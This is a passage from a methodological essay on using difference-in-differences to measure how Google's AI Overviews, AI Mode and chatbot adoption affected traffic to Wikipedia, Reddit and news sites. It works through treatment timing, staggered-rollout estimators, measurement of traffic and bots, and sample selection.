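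The published figures imply a surprisingly large loss during the test itself. The test weeks make up 54 of the 146 days, from 22 March to 14 May. For the overall average to be 220.5 when the other 92 days average 243.7, the test weeks must average about 181:

$$\frac{54 \times 181 + 92 \times 243.7}{146} \approx 220.5$$

English articles were already losing three-quarters as many views during a limited test as they lost after everyone in the US had the product. AI Overviews are unlikely to have caused a loss that large during the test. If the test reached, say, 5% of US searches and worked exactly like the full product, each article should have lost only about 12 views a day.

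The late-May restrictions can explain only part of this. They would have reduced the loss after the launch and so brought the two figures closer together, but to explain all of it, Google would have had to cut AI answers back almost to their test level. More likely, English traffic was falling relative to the comparison languages for some other reason that began in or before the spring. Seasonal differences are an obvious candidate, since the comparison group included Hindi, Indonesian and Japanese. The October data point the same way. In a test with an artificial launch in March 2024, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant fall in English search traffic relative to German or French.

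Whatever lowered English traffic during the test weeks may have continued after the launch. If it continued to reduce traffic by 181 views a day until August, AI Overviews would account for only the remaining 63 views, or 4.3% of the pre-treatment average of 1,458. That is close to the estimate of about 5% in the October version, which uses different data, though the agreement could be a coincidence. If the cause was a seasonal difference, it probably grew between April and July, and AI Overviews would account for even less of the decline.

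Moving the treatment date from March to May should have raised the estimate, by about a tenth according to the April re-estimate and by half according to the formula. The headline effect instead fell from about 15% to about 5% between the versions, so the other changes must have more than offset this increase.

Dropping weeks also has drawbacks. It moves the two periods further apart, so the parallel-trends assumption has to hold across a longer gap. In the April data, the remaining pre-launch days run from late October to 21 March and the remaining post-launch days from mid-May to mid-August, so the analyst compares winter with summer even more directly than with all weeks included. The estimate also no longer covers people's first reactions to the product, which may differ from their later habits.

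Some researchers have enough data to end their analysis before the transition starts. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied newspapers that told AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay off their sites. Most did so in the second half of 2023, so Zhao and Berman ended their main analysis before May 2024. This keeps the effect of AI Overviews out of their estimate that blocking cut traffic by about 7% over the six weeks after it began. Researchers who study AI Overviews can't do this because they need data from after May 2024.

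### Other events at the same time

Even when the treatment date is correct, other events around it can confound the estimate. Google regularly releases *core updates*, broad revisions of its search ranking system, and two of them fell close to the dates in these studies.

The first update ran from 5 March to 19 April 2024, overlapping four of the test weeks in the April version of the Wikipedia study. A ranking change that raised or lowered traffic to all editions by the same proportion would cancel out in a proportional model, but not in the raw counts that the April version used, because the average English article gets much more traffic.

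The second update began on 15 August 2024, the day of the six-country expansion and the Reddit study's treatment date. The regression would count any boost that this update gave ordinary Reddit threads as an effect of AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues' check for jumps after earlier events doesn't work here, because the update was never in effect without the expansion.

Data on people who already had AI Overviews might help separate the effect of the August international expansion from that of the ranking update. Reddit has many communities devoted to American cities, and most of their members had the feature from May. The expansion should have changed little for them, whereas a ranking update would have reached them like everyone else. A jump in their comments in late August would therefore suggest a cause other than the expansion. That cause could be the ranking update or the new display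 of links, which Google released in the US on the same day as the expansion.

Zhao and Berman faced the same overlap in their study of newspapers. Visits from search engines to 30 large news sites held steady until May 2024 and then fell. AI Overviews and the August update could each have reduced those visits, so Zhao and Berman present the decline as background and do not estimate a causal effect from it.

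AI products from other companies complicate the dates too. On 13 May 2024, one day before Google's US launch, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a stronger model that free ChatGPT users could also use. It was available in Germany and France as well, so much of its effect on Wikipedia should cancel in the October version. If Americans adopted it faster, the estimate for AI Overviews would include some of GPT-4o's effect. Microsoft also added AI answers to Bing that summer, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note in the April version. This matters less because Google handles about 90% of searches.

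A longer "after" period includes more events of this kind. The October version runs to December 2024 and includes the August core update, while the April version ends the day before that update began.

### Dates taken from the data

An analyst with a traffic series and no obvious launch date might use an algorithm to find when traffic changed. Zhao and Berman used one called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which splits a series into stretches with different averages and adds a penalty for each extra split, so that it doesn't react to every small fluctuation. They applied it to daily visits to newspapers, with seasonal patterns removed, and it placed the main breaks in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

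Using an algorithm to find a break in a traffic series is a reasonable way to describe the series, but the break it finds can't then serve as the treatment date in an ordinary significance test. The algorithm chose the date because traffic changed there, so a test for a change at that date will nearly always find one. The usual 5% threshold assumes that the analyst fixed the date without looking at the outcome.

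A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a product has no effect at all, and an analyst tries 12 possible dates, each of which gives an independent estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The chance that at least one of them passes the 5% test is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If the analyst tries 12 dates and keeps the one with the biggest estimated loss, that loss will average about 3.3%, roughly the size of effect these studies try to detect. Real estimates for neighbouring dates share most of their data, so 12 dates amount to fewer than 12 independent tries, but the bias is in the same direction.

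Researchers can remove part of the problem by finding the date using half of the websites and estimating the effect on the other half, so that chance movements at individual sites no longer influence both steps. But a shock that hit every site on the same day, such as a ranking update, will still produce a break in the first half and an apparent effect in the second. There are also statistical tests for breaks at unknown dates, which require stronger evidence to account for the search across dates. Neither method identifies what caused the break.

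For their causal analysis, Zhao and Berman date each publisher's decision to block crawlers by checking archived copies of robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The treatment date therefore comes from a record of what the publisher did, not from the traffic they are trying to explain. They use the detected breaks in traffic only to describe its decline.

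Choosing among Google's announced steps reduces the risk of this kind of error but doesn't remove it. An analyst who tries 22 March, 14 May and 15 August and reports only the largest effect has still searched over three dates. Fixing the date before looking at the results avoids this. If several dates are defensible, publishing an estimate for each lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice. Zhang and colleagues did this for May and August.

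## Launches that arrive in several waves

Google's rollout gives researchers several treatment dates instead of one. They can put every country and date into the regression from the opening section and estimate a single β. Economists worked this way for years, and they call the method two-way fixed effects because it includes a constant for each unit and each period. It works if the product's effect stays the same over time. If the effect grows, as it will when people need months to change their habits, the estimate can be far too small or even have the wrong sign.

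### Two launch dates in one regression

Suppose AI answers reach country A in month 2 and country B in month 3, and don't reach country C during the study. A reference site has an edition in each country, and without AI answers each edition would get 1,000 visits a day in every month. AI answers reduce an edition's traffic by 20 visits a day in their first month in a country and by 80 a day in their second.

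| Visits per day | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (launch in month 2) | 1,000 | 980 | 920 |
| Country B (launch in month 3) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Country C (no launch) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The product reduced daily visits by 20, 80 and 20 in the three exposed country-months, an average loss of 40. The pooled regression estimates a loss of 20. Without country C in the data, it estimates a gain of 10, even though visits fell in every exposed country-month.

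In month 3, the regression uses country A as a comparison for country B, even though A already has the product. A's traffic falls by another 60 visits as the effect grows, while B's falls by 20. The regression treats A's fall as the change B would have had without a launch, so it estimates that the product added 40 visits in B.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that the pooled estimate is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like this one. The example contains four:

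| Comparison | Months before | Months after | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 1 | 2 and 3 | −50 | 1/3 |
| B against C | 1 and 2 | 3 | −20 | 1/3 |
| A against B, before B's launch | 1 | 2 | −20 | 1/6 |
| B against A, after A's launch | 2 | 3 | +40 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is −20. Only the last comparison is faulty, because its comparison country already has the product. Without country C, only the last two rows remain, each weighted one half, and they average +10.

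The weights depend on each group's size and on how its months divide between exposed and unexposed. A launch near the middle of the data gets the most weight, so adding a few months at either end can change the estimate even if the effects stay the same.

If the product had taken a steady 20 visits a day, all four comparisons would have given −20, and so would the pooled regression. When the effect fades, pooling overstates the loss instead. If the loss were 80 visits a day in the first month and 20 in the second, the pooled regression would give a loss of 80, but the true average would be 60.

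The same result can be written in terms of the individual effects. Let $\tau_j$ be the effect in exposed country-month $j$, and let $\tilde{D}_j$ be what remains of the exposure indicator after the fixed effects have absorbed what they can. If parallel trends and no anticipation hold, then

$$\beta = \sum_j w_j\,\tau_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tilde{D}_j}{\sum_k \tilde{D}_k}$$

where both sums run over exposed observations only. With all three countries, the weights are ½ for A in month 2, zero for A in month 3 and ½ for B in month 3, so the largest effect counts for nothing. With only A and B, the weights are 1, −½ and ½, and the largest effect enters with its sign reversed.

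Economists worried that this flaw had biased many published findings. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to re-run 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers with staggered treatment dates. Replacing the pooled regression with a newer estimator changed the sign of 12% to 15% of the estimates. The two estimates had opposite signs and differed significantly in only 3% to 4% of cases, so noise could explain most of the reversals.

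That is reassuring for economics in general, but less so for AI launches. In the average regression in Hull's sample, 40% of units were never treated, so there were many sound comparisons. There are far fewer when a product soon reaches almost every country.

### Estimating each launch separately

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) avoid the faulty comparison by estimating a separate effect for each launch group in each period after its launch, using the formula in the opening section. They combine these effects only at the end.

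1. Sort the units into groups by launch date. In the example, A and B are each a group, and C is unexposed. Drop any unit that already had the product when the data began. As *Difference-in-Differences with "Bad Controls"* (2026) explains, parallel trends can't reveal the effect on such a unit, and it is no use as a comparison without further assumptions.
2. Apply the formula to each group and period, with only those units that still don't have the product as the comparison. For A in month 2, the comparison is B and C, and the effect is −20. For A in month 3, only C qualifies, and the effect is −80. For B in month 3, C gives −20.
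3. Average the effects, with weights that the analyst chooses.

The third step matters because each way of averaging estimates a different effect. Counting each exposed country-month equally gives −40. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023), a study of online doctor consultations and antibiotic prescribing, averages within each launch group, then across groups. In the example, that gives −50 for A and −20 for B, or −35 overall. Averaging by time since launch gives −20 for the first month and −80 for the second, but the second figure comes from country A alone. If A and B reacted differently, part of the apparent growth would come from B dropping out of the average.

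Sun and Abraham (2021) address the same problem in event studies, which estimate a separate gap for each period before and after a launch. In a pooled event study, the coefficient for the third month after launch can pick up effects from other months. They instead estimate separate coefficients for each launch group, using never-exposed or last-exposed units as the comparison, and average them weighted by group size. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2024) fit the unit and period constants on unexposed observations only, use them to predict what each exposed unit would have done without the product, and average the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. Their method uses every period before the launch, whereas Callaway and Sant'Anna's basic version measures changes from the last period before it. Using more periods usually makes the estimate more precise, but the parallel-trends assumption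 has to hold over all of them. In Hull's replications, standard errors were on average 9% larger than the pooled regression's with Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method and 40% larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's.

These methods usually measure changes in visits or in their logarithms. Wooldridge (2023) adapted the approach to Poisson regression, which models proportional changes, by giving each launch group its own coefficient in each period after its launch. If a comparison edition falls from 500 visits to 450, an exposed edition that began at 1,000 should have fallen to 900. If it fell to 880, the product cost it 20 visits, or 2.2%. Switching to Poisson regression doesn't help if the analyst keeps a single coefficient. In the example, comparing B with A between months 2 and 3 gives

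$$\frac{980/1{,}000}{920/980} - 1 = +4.4\%$$

which is the same false gain in percentage form.

In their practitioner's guide, Baker and colleagues advise analysts to decide first which average effect they want, then state the assumption that identifies it, and only then pick an estimator. A pooled regression reverses this order, because the analyst picks the estimator first and that choice determines the average. For an AI launch, the average loss per exposed country-month and the loss a year after launch are both reasonable targets, and the example shows that they can differ widely.

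### Why the Wikipedia study avoids the problem

Although AI Overviews launched in waves, only the English edition becomes exposed in the Wikipedia study, so no already exposed edition serves as a comparison for a newly exposed one. In the April version of the study, the countries representing the four comparison languages were all in the August wave, and the data end the day before that wave.

English Wikipedia's readers got AI Overviews in stages, however. The October version's estimate therefore averages months when fewer than half of English readers had the feature with months when many more did. This doesn't bias the comparison, but the loss at the end of 2024 was probably larger than the average.

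Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use only one launch wave, so they cannot test whether the loss recurs. If AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia in May, visits to Japanese Wikipedia should also have fallen relative to the German and French editions after the August launch in Japan. Portuguese Wikipedia should show a smaller drop because many of its readers live outside Brazil. Visits to German Wikipedia should then have fallen after the 2025 launch in Germany.

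American school holidays or the US election might explain a drop in English traffic, but they can't explain drops in three other languages on two later dates. Failing to find this pattern would be harder to interpret, because Google may show AI answers less often in some languages than in others. Running the test as one pooled regression would bring back the faulty comparison, because English traffic, still adjusting to the product, would be part of the benchmark for Japanese.

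### Publishers who block AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman had many treatment dates because each newspaper decided when to block AI companies' crawlers. Of the 30 newspapers in their main sample, 24 did so. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare each week's new blockers with newspapers that had not yet blocked or never did, from 12 weeks before the decision to six weeks after it. If a newspaper later lifted its block, they dropped its data from that week on.

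The analysis was repeated with three sources of traffic data. The estimates below are changes in the logarithm of weekly visits, so −0.07 is a loss of about 7%, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Traffic data | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 (−0.141 to −0.007) | −0.073 (−0.111 to −0.034) |
| Semrush | −0.069 (−0.145 to 0.007) | −0.040 (−0.080 to −0.001) |
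| Comscore | −0.065 (−0.150 to 0.021) | −0.065 (−0.116 to −0.014) |

The two methods give very similar estimates for two of the three sources, perhaps because a six-week effect has little time to grow. The pooled regression's intervals are 40% to 50% narrower, so using it alone would have produced three significant losses instead of one. The one significant loss under Callaway and Sant'Anna's method is in the SimilarWeb data, which are the most likely of the three to include visits by the crawlers. Comscore records the browsing of real households, and its estimate is similar in size but much less certain.

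Publishers choose when to block, so a newspaper might block because its traffic is already falling. Zhao and Berman found that a fall in traffic one week did not predict blocking the next. They also assigned random blocking dates to the newspapers 50 times, and no draw produced a loss as large as the one estimated from the actual dates. With a longer window, the estimate stays negative but is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The effect may fade, or there may be too few comparison newspapers left to measure it, since most of the blocking took place within half a year and only six newspapers never blocked.

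### People who take up chatbots

The same method works when the units are people. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed the desktop browsing of 2,041 Americans who started using an AI chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. They used people who started later as the comparison and left out people who never started, who may differ in other ways. A person counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks of use. With 48 adoption weeks and a year of data, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method produced 2,448 effects, which they averaged by time since adoption.

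Adopters made 18 more searches a week in the first three weeks, on top of an earlier average of about 33. This increase is largely a by-product of how adoption is defined, because someone who uses a chatbot three weeks in a row must be at the computer in those weeks. There was no clear change from week 3 to week 19. From week 20 on, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a drop of 22%. A study that stopped after four months would have missed this effect, and a pooled regression would have used earlier adopters, whose effect was growing, as comparisons for new adopters.

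Padilla and colleagues also estimated the later effect separately for three waves of adopters, which the Wikipedia study does not do. The first wave made 6.4 fewer searches a week and the second made 0.1 more, neither significantly different from zero. The third made 18.8 fewer. Padilla and colleagues conclude that the waves don't differ meaningfully, but the gap between the second and third is roughly twice its standard error. The third wave includes the weeks in spring 2023 when Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to everyone. Google searches didn't fall in this wave, so its members must have cut back on other search engines, presumably Bing. Adopting a chatbot may have meant something different for them, which the overall average of 7.1 fewer searches would not show.

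The study found no significant effect on visits to Wikipedia, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 88% to a gain of 72%. The result therefore can't rule out the 5% loss found in the Wikipedia study, or a loss many times larger.

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used the same company's browsing data from 2019 to 2024 and also relied on people adopting at different times. It found a lasting increase in the number of different websites that adopters visited and a short-lived rise in searching. The rise in searching resembles the first three weeks in Padilla and colleagues' results, so it may also come from people being unusually active online when they first try a chatbot. The increase in different websites is harder to reconcile with Padilla and colleagues' finding that visits to sites outside the 500 largest fell by about a quarter, though people could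 visit more sites while spending less time on each.

### Other staggered rollouts

Treatment dates set by a company are better than dates chosen by users, because users don't control when they get access. OpenAI opened its search feature, ChatGPT Search, to different tiers of users at different times. In *Answering Without Referring*, Shi, Zhu and Gu used these dates and browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that wider access cut traditional searches by 9.4%, according to PPC Land. The tiers still differ, since people who pay for a chatbot probably use it more, and an average over tiers may not describe either paying or free users.

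*Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, by Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, is the closest application of this approach to outside platforms. It combines weekly traffic data for many websites with the staggered rollout of AI features on Google Search. Its theoretical model predicts that AI summaries lower the share of searchers who click and the number of pages each visitor reads, but can raise total visits if they expose more people to a site. Effects that differ in sign across websites are another reason to estimate each launch separately, because a pooled regression could offset a gain at one kind of site with a loss at another, or give either a negative weight.

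### When the comparisons run out

None of these methods can supply a comparison group once every group has been treated. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) gives the usual advice for a treatment that eventually reaches everyone, which is to analyze only the periods when some group is still untreated. In the example, without country C, the only effect that can be estimated is the loss of 20 visits in A in month 2.

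The EU was the last large region to get AI Overviews, starting in March 2025. If EU countries are the comparison group, researchers can follow the American launch for about ten months, the August 2024 wave for seven and the October 2024 wave for five. To study the EU launch itself, they would need to compare it with places that still lacked the feature. The chatbot users studied by Padilla and colleagues took about five months to cut back on searching, so researchers might find no effect from the October wave even if the eventual effect is large.

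Estimates for later weeks after adoption are also less reliable because they rely on fewer comparisons. Only people who adopted a chatbot in the first weeks have more than 35 weeks of data after adoption, and only the last few adopters remain to compare them with. Padilla and colleagues' estimates for those weeks are very noisy, and they all come from the end of 2023, so a seasonal difference between the two small groups could be mistaken for an effect of adoption.

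### A second product on top of the first

A long study period may also include the launch of another product. The Reddit study covers both Google's AI Overviews and its later AI Mode, the conversational version of its search. Google began giving Americans early access to AI Mode in May 2025 and launched it globally on 21 August. Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December 2025 and added a second treatment date to the regression. Some coefficients therefore measure the effect of AI Overviews, and others measure the change after AI Mode arrived.

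| Gain in comments per ordinary community per day, relative to adult ones | After AI Overviews | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Communities where posts alone give most of the value | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Communities built on discussion | 17.2 | 4.6 |

These totals combine the published coefficients. The discussion-based communities lost almost three-quarters of their gain and ended up level with the others. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who can ask the AI follow-up questions have less need to read discussion threads.

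The regression can't separate the effect of AI Mode from a change in the effect of AI Overviews. Let $\tau_O$ be the gain from AI Overviews in late 2025 and $\tau_M$ the extra effect of AI Mode. The data show only the sum $\tau_O + \tau_M$, because no ordinary community had one product without the other. To estimate $\tau_M$, the regression assumes that $\tau_O$ stayed at its average for the previous year. If the gain from AI Overviews was shrinking anyway, the estimate of $\tau_M$ includes that decline.

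Zhang and colleagues defend their reading by pointing out that the gain held steady from April to July 2025 and fell only after the August launch, which counts against a slow fade. But Americans, Reddit's largest group of users, started to get AI Mode in May, so some decline should have appeared by July unless few people used it at first. Reddit also introduced age checks for adult content in the UK on 25 July 2025, which probably reduced activity in adult communities. That would make ordinary communities look better by comparison, so the true decline after AI Mode may be larger than the estimate.

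AI Mode's rollout offers a way to separate its effect from that of AI Overviews. From May to August 2025, communities about American cities could serve as the treated group, and communities about cities in countries that did not yet have AI Mode could serve as the comparison. Both groups would already have had AI Overviews, so a gap opening between them would point to AI Mode. Adding adult communities or content types as a third difference would need care. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) shows that when launch dates vary, a pooled regression with three differences is even more prone to faulty comparisons than one with two.

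## Measuring traffic and activity on the outside platform

The formulas so far take the outcome, $Y_{it}$, as given. The researcher has to decide what to count, and that decision can change the size of the estimate or even its sign. Studies of AI launches have mostly used four kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | Used in | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | Wikipedia study, April version | Every load of an article, however the reader got there | Whether the reader came from a search engine |
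| Search referrals | Wikipedia study, October version | Arrivals from outside search engines | Further clicks within the site, and arrivals that carry no record of their source |
| Comments and commenters | Reddit study | Visible participation | People who read and never post |
| Commercial estimates | Zhao and Berman's newspaper study | A company's model of a site's visits | Any change that the company's data or model doesn't pick up |

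### From page views to search visits

Readers reach a Wikipedia article through search results, bookmarks, links on other websites and links in other articles. AI Overviews directly affect only visits from search, so counting all page views dilutes the effect. This is why Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan switched to search referrals.

A drop in search arrivals causes a smaller percentage drop in total page views, as a rough calculation for Wikipedia shows. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite industry reports that 70–80% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from search, and research that puts clicks from one article to another at about 40% of all traffic. These figures are compatible if the first is a share of arrivals and the second is a share of all page views. In that case, 60 of every 100 page views are arrivals, and about 45 of those come from search. If AI Overviews reduce search arrivals by 5%, total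 page views fall by 2.25% if nothing else changes, and by 3.75% if clicks between articles fall in proportion to arrivals.

By the same arithmetic, the April version's 15% fall in page views would require a fall of at least 20% in search arrivals. The October version measured search arrivals directly and found a fall of about 5%. Switching from page views to search arrivals should have made the estimated fall larger, so the switch can't explain why the estimate shrank.

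The narrower measure can miss part of the loss. Someone who lands on an article about Napoleon may go on to read about Waterloo and Wellington, and if an AI answer replaces the first visit, Wikipedia loses all three page views. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan don't estimate this additional loss because the public data show only the last step before each page view, not whole sessions. The 40% figure gives a rough upper bound. It implies about two internal clicks for every three arrivals, so 100 million lost search visits a month could mean up to 167 million lost page views. The true number is probably lower, because people satisfied by a two-sentence summary are unlikely to have read much more.

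The loss also differs between articles. Dimitrov and Flöck (2018) compared English articles by the share of their views that comes from search and by how often readers continue from them to other articles. Wikipedia would lose the most page views per lost visit on articles that get most of their readers from search and where many of those readers continue to other articles.

### What the clickstream files record

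The search referrals come from Wikimedia's monthly *clickstream* files. Each row lists a source, an article and the number of times readers went from one to the other. When a reader follows a link, the browser normally sends the new site the address of the previous page, called the *referrer*. According to Wikimedia's documentation, *Research:Wikipedia clickstream*, the files list other Wikipedia articles by name and group all other referrers into a few broad classes, including search engines, other external sites and empty referrers. The March 2016 file for English Wikipedia held 25 million pairs of source and article, drawn from 6.8 billion requests.

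The October version uses the search-engine class, which combines all engines, so a visit from Bing counts the same as one from Google. The files also don't show the reader's country. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan decided against using the class for other websites as a comparison outcome because AI Overviews may also cut traffic to those websites, and so reduce clicks from them to Wikipedia.

Other Wikimedia data could provide the missing country breakdown. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker, set out a plan for daily counts of search referrals by country, language and device. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described the resulting dataset, which lists individual search engines and groups small categories as "other". A researcher could use these counts to compare American and British readers of English Wikipedia between May and August 2024,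 when only the Americans had AI Overviews. This would remove the problem of mixed readership, but the researcher could no longer match articles, because the counts cover whole editions.

### Google's objection

Google disputes the referral measure, as Southern reported in September 2026. The company generally defends AI Overviews by saying that people search more and see more links on the page, as quoted in Social Media Today. According to Samaa TV, Google has also said that clicks to websites are stable and slightly higher in quality, but it has not released figures.

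The argument about extra searches doesn't apply to referrals, because they are a total. Click rates don't reflect a rise in the number of searches, but referrals do. If people search 10% more and click 10% less often per search, referrals barely change. Clicks on links inside an AI Overview should be in the total too, since they also come from a Google page.

A fairer complaint is that the measure counts a ten-second visit the same as a ten-minute one. If AI Overviews remove mostly short visits, a 5% loss of visits overstates the loss of reading. The available evidence suggests otherwise. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment that found no measurable difference in time on site, bounce rates or returns to search between clicks made with and without AI summaries.

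The measure's main weakness is that it relies on the referrer. In an earlier investigation of falling traffic from Google, the Wikimedia Foundation (2019) warned that some encrypted connections deliberately send no referrer, so visits from Google can appear to fall when only the labelling has changed. Difference-in-differences removes this error if it grows equally in every language, but not if it grows only where the new product launches. Suppose the share of American search visits that carry a referrer had slipped from 95% to 90% when Google redesigned its results page. Americans make up about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers, so measured English referrals would have fallen by about 2% even if the number of visits had not changed.

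There is no sign that this happened, and the clickstream files can be used to check. Search visits that lose their referrer are counted as having an empty referrer, so if mislabelling explained the result, that category should have grown in English relative to German and French from May 2024.

### Automated readers

Some traffic that looks human comes from programs. Wikimedia tries to exclude these programs from the clickstream by checking the label each one uses to identify itself and by discarding clients that make requests too fast. According to the guide *Wikipedia Clickstream*, bots that make requests slowly probably remain.

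In 2025, Wikimedia's analysts noticed a rise in apparently human traffic that turned out to come from sophisticated bots, many of them collecting text to train AI systems, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. The foundation improved its filters, applied them retroactively to the data from March to August, and found that human traffic was down about 8% from the year before. Marshall Miller, a senior director of product at the foundation, attributed the decline to generative AI and social media in a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025).

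That 8% is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group, so it doesn't confirm or contradict the Wikipedia study's 5%. It is also reliable only if Wikimedia filtered out bots equally thoroughly in both years. If Wikimedia had filtered the 2025 months more thoroughly than the 2024 months, part of the fall would be bots it had stopped counting.

Bot traffic biases a DiD estimate when it changes differently in the treated and comparison groups. For example, an edition might have 980 human visits and 20 bot visits. If an AI product removes 5% of the human visits, 931 remain. If bot visits rise to 60 over the same months, the total is 991, and the measured loss is 0.9%. Search Engine Journal reports that AI bots had increased Wikimedia's bandwidth use by 50% since January 2024, so this risk was present in the study window. Companies that train AI models probably find English text the most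 attractive, in which case bots would hide some of the loss of human visits to the English edition.

This error affects search referrals less than page views. A crawler working through a list of articles doesn't arrive from a search page, so its requests are counted under empty referrers unless it fakes a referrer. Wikimedia's documentation lists unidentified bots among the main suspected causes of empty referrers.

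### Comments count a different group of people

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit's position in search explains why it gained comments while Wikipedia lost visits. Reddit seldom ranked near the top of the ordinary results but became one of the most cited sources in AI Overviews after its data deal with Google. Research reported by Search Engine Journal supports this. Among the ten sources that AI Overviews cite most, Reddit received 21.0% of the citations and Wikipedia 5.7%.

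The outcomes differ as well, which could explain part of the contrast. For example, a community might get 1,000 visits a day, 20 of which lead to a comment. If AI answers take away 100 visitors who only wanted to know which screwdriver to buy and would never have commented, visits fall by 10% and comments stay at 20. If citations also bring in five people who each post a comment, comments rise by 25% and visits still fall.

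Comments can therefore rise while Reddit loses readers, who are the audience for its advertising. Comments are still a good measure of the supply of new human-written text, since a forum can lose many silent visitors without losing any of that text. Determining whether readership moved with participation would require Reddit's own visit logs.

### Counts too small to publish

According to its documentation, Wikimedia removes any pair of source and article with 10 or fewer visits in a month. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan write that counts below 10 are removed, and the smallest published count in their sample is 10. Under either rule, when an article's search visits drop below the threshold, that month's file has no search count for the article, and the analyst knows only that the number was small.

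Dropping these months would bias the estimate, because an article that lost most of its visitors to AI answers would vanish from the data just when it had something to show. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan keep them and fill in a value. In the main analysis, a missing English count becomes 10, roughly the highest it could have been, and a missing German or French count becomes 0, the lowest. Both choices make the English loss look smaller. An appendix tries the other three combinations:

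| Missing English count | Missing German or French count | Loss against German | Loss against French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.45% | 4.82% |
| 0 | 10 | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.45% | 4.82% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5% | 4.9% |

Only the value filled in for missing comparison-language counts makes a visible difference, so very few English counts are missing. The size of the difference also shows how many German and French counts are missing. Replacing 0 with 10 changes the German coefficient by 0.0005, so it raised average German traffic after the launch by about 0.05%. The average was 557 visits, so the increase was about 0.28 visits, and about 3% of German article-months must have gone from 0 to 10. The same calculation for French gives about 4%.

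A few missing counts of 10 or less hardly affect a model that weights articles by their traffic. They would matter much more in a regression on logarithms, where an increase from 1 visit to 10 is as large as an increase from 1,000 to 10,000.

### How articles get into the sample

The April version drew its articles from those that had appeared on a list of the 1,000 most-viewed pages. Units chosen because they once did unusually well tend to decline later, which is known as *regression to the mean*. An article often gets onto such a list because of a death, a film release or a scandal, and then its traffic returns to normal.

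Suppose an article normally gets 500 views a day, but a news event brings 14,600 extra views on one day before the launch. The surge raises the daily average to 600 over the 146 days of the April version's "before" period. If the article gets its usual 500 views a day after the launch, the average falls by 17% even though the launch had no effect.

Subtracting a comparison edition removes this only if the same event caused an equally large surge there. If the other edition normally gets 100 views a day and the event brought 1,460 extra, its average falls from 110 to 100, or 9%. The double subtraction then gives an entirely false loss of 90 views a day, or 8% in proportional terms. Events that interest English readers most tend to produce this pattern. The bias reverses for articles whose surge came after the launch, so its overall direction depends on how many articles are of each kind.

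In the April data, views fell by 9% to 38% in all five language editions. This kind of selection would produce such a drop, but so could seasonal differences, and the averages alone can't separate the two.

For the October version, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan instead kept every matched article that had existed since November 2023 and had at least 10 search visits in both editions in each of the five months before the launch. Because an article needs traffic in every month, it can't qualify through a one-day spike. The rule also uses only data from before the launch, so the product can't influence which articles are in the sample. The sample has about ten times as many articles as in the April version, so the estimate covers many ordinary subjects.

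Some selection remains because the threshold is much harder for German articles to meet than for English ones. Before the launch, a quarter of the German articles had 38 or fewer search visits a month, compared with 159 or fewer for English articles. Some small German articles will have met the threshold by luck and fallen back later, which makes the English loss look too small. But the bottom quarter of German articles accounts for at most 1.5% of German search visits, so the effect on the estimate is tiny.

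A larger concern is that the sample excludes articles created after November 2023, so nothing replaces the subjects that people stop looking up. An article about a film released in January 2024 loses readers through the spring in every language, and the article about the next hit film is not in the data. These losses cancel if interest fades at the same proportional rate in English, German and French.

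Surges in traffic also remain. One German article received 3.1 million search visits in a single month before the launch, about 0.2% of the German total for all five months. The estimated English loss is about 5%, so a handful of such surges could noticeably change the estimate.

### Traffic figures from commercial vendors

Most websites don't publish their traffic, so outsiders rely on estimates sold by companies such as Similarweb and Semrush. These companies observe the browsing of a panel of users, add data from partners and public sources, and use statistical models to extrapolate to everyone else. Journalists quote the results as if they were counts. DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, for example, used Similarweb figures to report that Wikipedia's daily visits fell from 165 million in March 2022 to 128 million in March 2025.

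Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, examined whether third-party estimates capture real changes in traffic. They plotted Similarweb's daily estimates of visits from Google and Bing to 7,791 popular websites in May 2024. Google suffered a worldwide disruption on 1 May, and Bing was down for several hours on 23 May. The estimates showed no clear effect of either event on the day it happened.

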